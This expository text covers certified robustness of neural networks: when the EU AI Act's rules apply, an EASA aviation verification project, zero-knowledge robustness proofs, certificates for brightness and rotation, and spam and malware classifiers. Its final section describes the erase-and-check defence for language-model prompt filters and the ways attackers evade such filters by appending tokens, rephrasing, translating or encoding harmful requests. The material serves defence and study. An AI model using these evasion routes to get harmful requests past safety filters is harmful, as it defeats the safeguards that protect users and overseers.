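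Article 15 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets two starting dates for the rules on high-risk systems:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the EU product laws listed in Annex I.

According to the regulation, compliance has been harder than expected partly because technical standards were late. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly after that, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A hospital or bank could therefore keep using an older classifier for years without Article 15 applying to it.

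### Aviation

Aviation has long required evidence before a system flies, so it is a natural place to look for certificates in use. Under the 2026 regulation, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it makes aviation rules about AI safety components, but the regulation does not apply Article 15 to aircraft directly.

The best-documented case is a project by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, which EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* page summarises. In 2023 they applied formal methods to a neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so an error would not directly affect an aircraft in flight.

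The network returns a number rather than a label, so robustness here means that small input changes cannot move the estimate too far. Slides from the HCSS (2023) conference list stability, robustness and monotonicity as the properties checked. Monotonicity here might mean that a higher wear reading never lengthens the predicted life. The team also checked data quality with statistical methods and assessed how well the formal tools scale.

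The partners concluded that formal methods can provide evidence for several of EASA's certification objectives, but that the tools need more development before they suit larger models. They deliberately did not recommend a particular tool. The problem is also a benchmark in the verification competition, where anyone can try it.

Detailed rules are still missing. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, from a follow-up project, describes areas where research must still find workable ways for applicants to comply. In the 2026 talk *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, Kirov described the planned industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 as still in development.

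There appears to be no public record of a supplier, in aviation or elsewhere, giving users a certificate that a deployed product is robust to adversarial examples. This is weak evidence about what companies do, since they may run verifiers internally without publishing the results. The cases below therefore come from experiments.

### Proofs from a provider who keeps the weights secret

A provider who runs a verifier can tell customers that their inputs are safe, but customers without the weights cannot check the claim. Label queries cannot settle it either, especially if the provider is dishonest. Cryptography offers a way out through zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, use them to prove robustness in a system called PANDA. It works as follows:

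1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a piece of data that reveals nothing about them but prevents the provider from changing them later.
2. The provider and the user agree on an input, an l-infinity radius and the score comparisons to prove.
3. The provider privately runs CROWN, the linear relaxation method, and commits to every intermediate number.
4. The provider generates a proof that these numbers follow from the committed weights and establish the claim.
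5. The user, or anyone else, checks the proof.

Repeating all of CROWN inside the cryptographic proof would be slow, so the provider searches for good linear bounds outside it and proves only that they are valid. Validity is easy to prove for a ReLU unit. For example, if the sum s entering the unit lies between −1 and 1, the upper line (s + 1)/2 must equal 0 at s = −1 and 1 at s = 1, and the lower line must pass through the origin with a slope of 0 or 1. The provider proves these facts without disclosing the range or the lines.

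Curved activation functions such as the sigmoid are harder, because a line that is above the curve at many sampled points might still fall below it between them. Zhong and colleagues show that checking four points is enough. The gap between a line and a smooth curve is smallest either at an end of the range or where the two have the same slope. An S-shaped curve has any given slope at no more than two points, so checking those two and the two ends covers the whole range.

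A point of equal slope outside the range needs no check, but announcing that it lies outside would leak information about the weights. For the right-hand point z, the provider therefore proves

(u − z)·(line at z − curve at z) ≥ 0,

where u is the upper end of the range. If z is below u, this forces the line to lie on or above the curve at z. If z is beyond u, the lines that CROWN selects satisfy the inequality anyway. The user learns only that it holds.

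The table gives average results per input on one processor core. The largest networks have about 2.9 million parameters.

| Network | Activation | CROWN alone | Proving | Checking | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical text classifier, 128 units per hidden layer | ReLU | 0.0001 s | 23 s | 0.8 s | 3 MB |
| MNIST, 1,024 units per hidden layer | ReLU | 0.44 s | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |
| MNIST, 1,024 units per hidden layer | Sigmoid | 0.47 s | 327 s | 14.1 s | 31 MB |
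| MNIST, 1,024 units per hidden layer | Tanh | 0.46 s | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB |

FairProof, an earlier system, handles networks of only about 100 parameters because it enumerates the combinations of unit states. PANDA's running time grows polynomially with the number of units. Applying the 300-input test to the large ReLU network would take about 19 hours of proving on one core and 48 minutes of checking, and would produce 5 GB of proofs. A customer could reasonably ask for that before signing a contract, but not with every prediction.

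### What the user still has to trust

The user no longer has to trust the provider's verifier, because a wrong bound would fail the check unless the provider could break the cryptography. The guarantee still depends on several other assumptions.

The provider might run a different network from the one it committed to, so a user can demand a second kind of proof, showing that each answer came from the committed weights. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examines zkCNN, a system that provides such proofs for image classifiers. zkCNN's security definition for predictions requires that a proof be rejected if the committed network would not give the claimed answer. zkCNN also offers proofs of a network's accuracy, but its designers give no security definition for them, so it is unclear exactly what these proofs guarantee.

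A provider who chooses the inputs could pick 300 images on which CROWN succeeds. Every proof would be valid, but the proofs would not show how robust the classifier is on the rest of the data. The user should therefore draw the inputs at random after the provider has committed to the weights. Certificates about training have a similar problem. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) certifies how well a model generalises relative to a committed dataset, but its threat model does not cover a provider who forges that dataset.

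PANDA's proofs also apply to a rounded version of the network, usually with 14-bit numbers, rather than the floating-point network that the provider may deploy. Zhong and colleagues report that PANDA certified every input they tested, but they tested only inputs that CROWN had already certified. The experiment therefore shows that rounding seldom prevents certification, but it could not have revealed a false certificate. The average difference between PANDA's results and CROWN's was at most 0.03% on the MNIST networks with ReLU, but 6.3% on the one with tanh, which could matter when a margin is close to zero. A rival system, Azkaban, accounts for the rounding with interval arithmetic, but this makes proving slower and proofs larger.

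Providers also have reason to be cautious about PANDA because it reveals the network's architecture, though they can disguise the exact dimensions with dummy layers. The published prototype uses versions of the cryptographic protocols that lack the zero-knowledge property, so it does not yet provide the promised secrecy. Zhong and colleagues expect the zero-knowledge versions to increase proving time by a small constant factor.

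The input is public in PANDA, which is a problem if it is a patient's record. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents SecureCROWN, which lets the user and the provider compute the bounds jointly while the user hides the input and the provider hides the weights. A run takes between 0.1 and 200 seconds. But SecureCROWN assumes that the provider follows the protocol, and it produces no proof that a third party could check. It suits a hospital that trusts its supplier to be honest but is not allowed to share its data. PANDA is a better choice for a customer who distrusts the provider.

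### Rotations and brightness

A proof does not help if its perturbation set leaves out changes that occur in practice, such as changes in brightness. Raising every value of a 224 by 224 colour photograph by 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves it an l2 distance of 155, yet most people would still recognise the picture. The largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify at σ = 0.5 is 1.91.

*TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) reports that random brightness changes of up to 40% reduced an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%. Random search works here, unlike with pixel noise, because the attacker controls a single number.

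A brightness change is also easier to smooth because it is a single number. The user adds the same random amount to every pixel, rather than separate noise to each, and takes a vote. Changing the brightness by a and then by b is the same as changing it by a + b, so the usual smoothing theorem applies in one dimension. With σ = 0.3 and a label that wins 95% of the votes, the certified brightness change is 0.3·Φ⁻¹(0.95) ≈ 0.49 in either direction. Li, Weber and colleagues call transformations that combine in this way resolvable, and treat contrast, translation and Gaussian blur similarly, with a noise distribution chosen for each.

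Two rotations of 10 degrees produce a slightly different image from one of 20, because rotated pixels fall between the points of the grid and software has to interpolate. The method for these cases samples many angles, certifies an l2 ball around each rotated image, and uses a Lipschitz bound to show that the balls cover every angle in between. Suppose an image moves at most 20 units of l2 distance per degree and each sampled image has a certified radius of 0.5. Sampling every 0.04 degrees is then enough, because every rotation is within 0.02 degrees, or 0.4 units, of a sampled one. Covering 30 degrees in both directions takes about 1,500 angles.

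On ImageNet, this method achieved a certified accuracy of 30.4% against every rotation within 30 degrees. For comparison, the ISO/IEC standard's example of a local robustness property is that a car keeps its label under rotations within 5 degrees.

These certificates cover the modelled transformation and some combinations, such as rotation with brightness, but not a shadow across half the image, a sticker on a road sign or a change of viewpoint. Even real brightness changes can fall outside the model. If a camera cuts off values above 1, raising a pixel of 0.8 by 0.4 and then lowering it by 0.4 gives 0.6, so the two changes no longer cancel. Li, Weber and colleagues also measured better accuracy under image corruptions that their method was not designed for, but this test result carries no guarantee.

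### Spam and malware

In some applications, only one kind of error benefits an attacker. A spammer wants the filter to label spam as legitimate, and has no reason to disguise legitimate mail as spam. In such cases, only the sensitive label, such as "spam" or "malware", needs a certificate.

Pfrommer and colleagues designed feature-convex networks for this situation in 2023. The network first computes features of the input with a known Lipschitz constant L, then applies a convex function to obtain a score, and returns the sensitive label if the score is positive. A convex function never falls below its tangent at any point. The tangent's slope therefore limits how fast the score can drop:

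certified radius = score / (L·‖slope‖).

For l1 distance, ‖slope‖ is the largest absolute entry of the slope. Computing the certificate takes one run of the network and one slope calculation, with no sampling or search.

For example, let the score be relu(x₁) + 2·relu(x₂) − 1, with the inputs themselves as features, so that L = 1. At (3, 2) the score is 6 and the slope is (1, 2), which gives an l1 radius of 6/2 = 3. The true distance to a label change is 4, because lowering x₂ below zero has no further effect.

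The formula fails for the other label. At (0.5, −0.1) the score is −0.5 and the slope is (1, 0). The same calculation would give a radius of 0.5, but raising x₂ by slightly more than 0.35 makes the score positive. A convex function can rise much faster than its tangent, which is why these networks certify only the sensitive label.

Distance poorly describes what spammers and malware authors do. If the features are word counts, an l1 radius of 3 protects against adding or removing three words, but a spammer can paste in 200 harmless ones. Li, Weber and colleagues note that attacks on malware detectors often change a limited set of features by large amounts while keeping the program working. If a feature-convex network uses the raw inputs as features, the inputs it accepts as legitimate form a convex set. An attacker can then use the evasion algorithms of Nelson and colleagues to find a nearly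 minimal change.

A monotone classifier suits some of these threats better. In the example above, raising either input never lowers the score, so an attacker who can only add content cannot remove the "malware" label. This holds for any amount of added content, so the perturbation set has no distance limit. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who deletes or rewrites the incriminating code, and a legitimate program with many features may trigger a false alarm.

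### Text and prompt filters

Zhong and colleagues motivate PANDA with a hospital model whose risk assessment should not change because of a typo or a synonym. The medical text classifiers in their proofs are fully connected networks, which take numbers as input, so a separate program first converts each sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. The proofs cover all embeddings within a given distance of the original, rather than typos and synonyms themselves, and many of those embeddings may not correspond to any sentence.

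Whether a particular typo falls within that distance depends on the conversion program, which the proof does not cover. A user can check a typo by converting the altered sentence and measuring how far its embedding has moved. Without such checks, it is unclear which changes to the text the radius covers.

Certifying changes to the words themselves avoids this gap, but the number of versions grows quickly. A sentence of 20 words with five permitted synonyms for each has 6²⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁵, versions. Smoothing can cover them without listing them. Suppose the user repeatedly keeps 10 random words of a 100-word text, masks the rest, and takes a vote on the resulting labels. If an attacker replaces any five words, the 10 kept words include none of them with probability

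(90·89·88·87·86) / (100·99·98·97·96) ≈ 58%.

Those votes cannot change, so the attack affects at most 42% of the vote, and a label with more than 92% is safe. The set of texts covered is too large in one respect, because any replacement word is allowed, and replacing a word with "not" can reverse a text's meaning. The set is also too small, because inserting a word shifts all the positions after it and the calculation no longer holds.

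Filters on language-model prompts, like spam filters, face a one-sided threat, in which an attacker adds text to a harmful request so that the filter labels it harmless. In 2023, Kumar and colleagues proposed a defence called erase-and-check. The filter checks the prompt and every version of it with up to d tokens (words or parts of words) erased from the end, and rejects the prompt if it flags any of them. If the filter flags a harmful request on its own, it must also reject that request followed by up to d extra tokens, because one of the erased versions is the original request.

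The guarantee does not depend on how the filter works. The detection rate under attack is at least the detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts, which a user can estimate from a random sample.

A major drawback is that the filter can reject harmless prompts. With d = 20 it examines 21 versions of each prompt, and if it wrongly flagged each version of a harmless prompt with an independent probability of 1%, it would reject 19% of harmless prompts. The real figure is probably lower because the versions resemble each other.

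Covering more kinds of insertion takes many more checks. If the attacker can insert one block of up to 20 tokens anywhere in a prompt, and the resulting prompt has 120 tokens, there are 2,211 versions to check. If the 20 tokens can be scattered, there are more than 10²².

However, attackers can rephrase the request, translate it, encode it or spread it over several messages instead of inserting anything. Each of these produces a new prompt, and the guarantee applies to it only if the filter flags the new wording.
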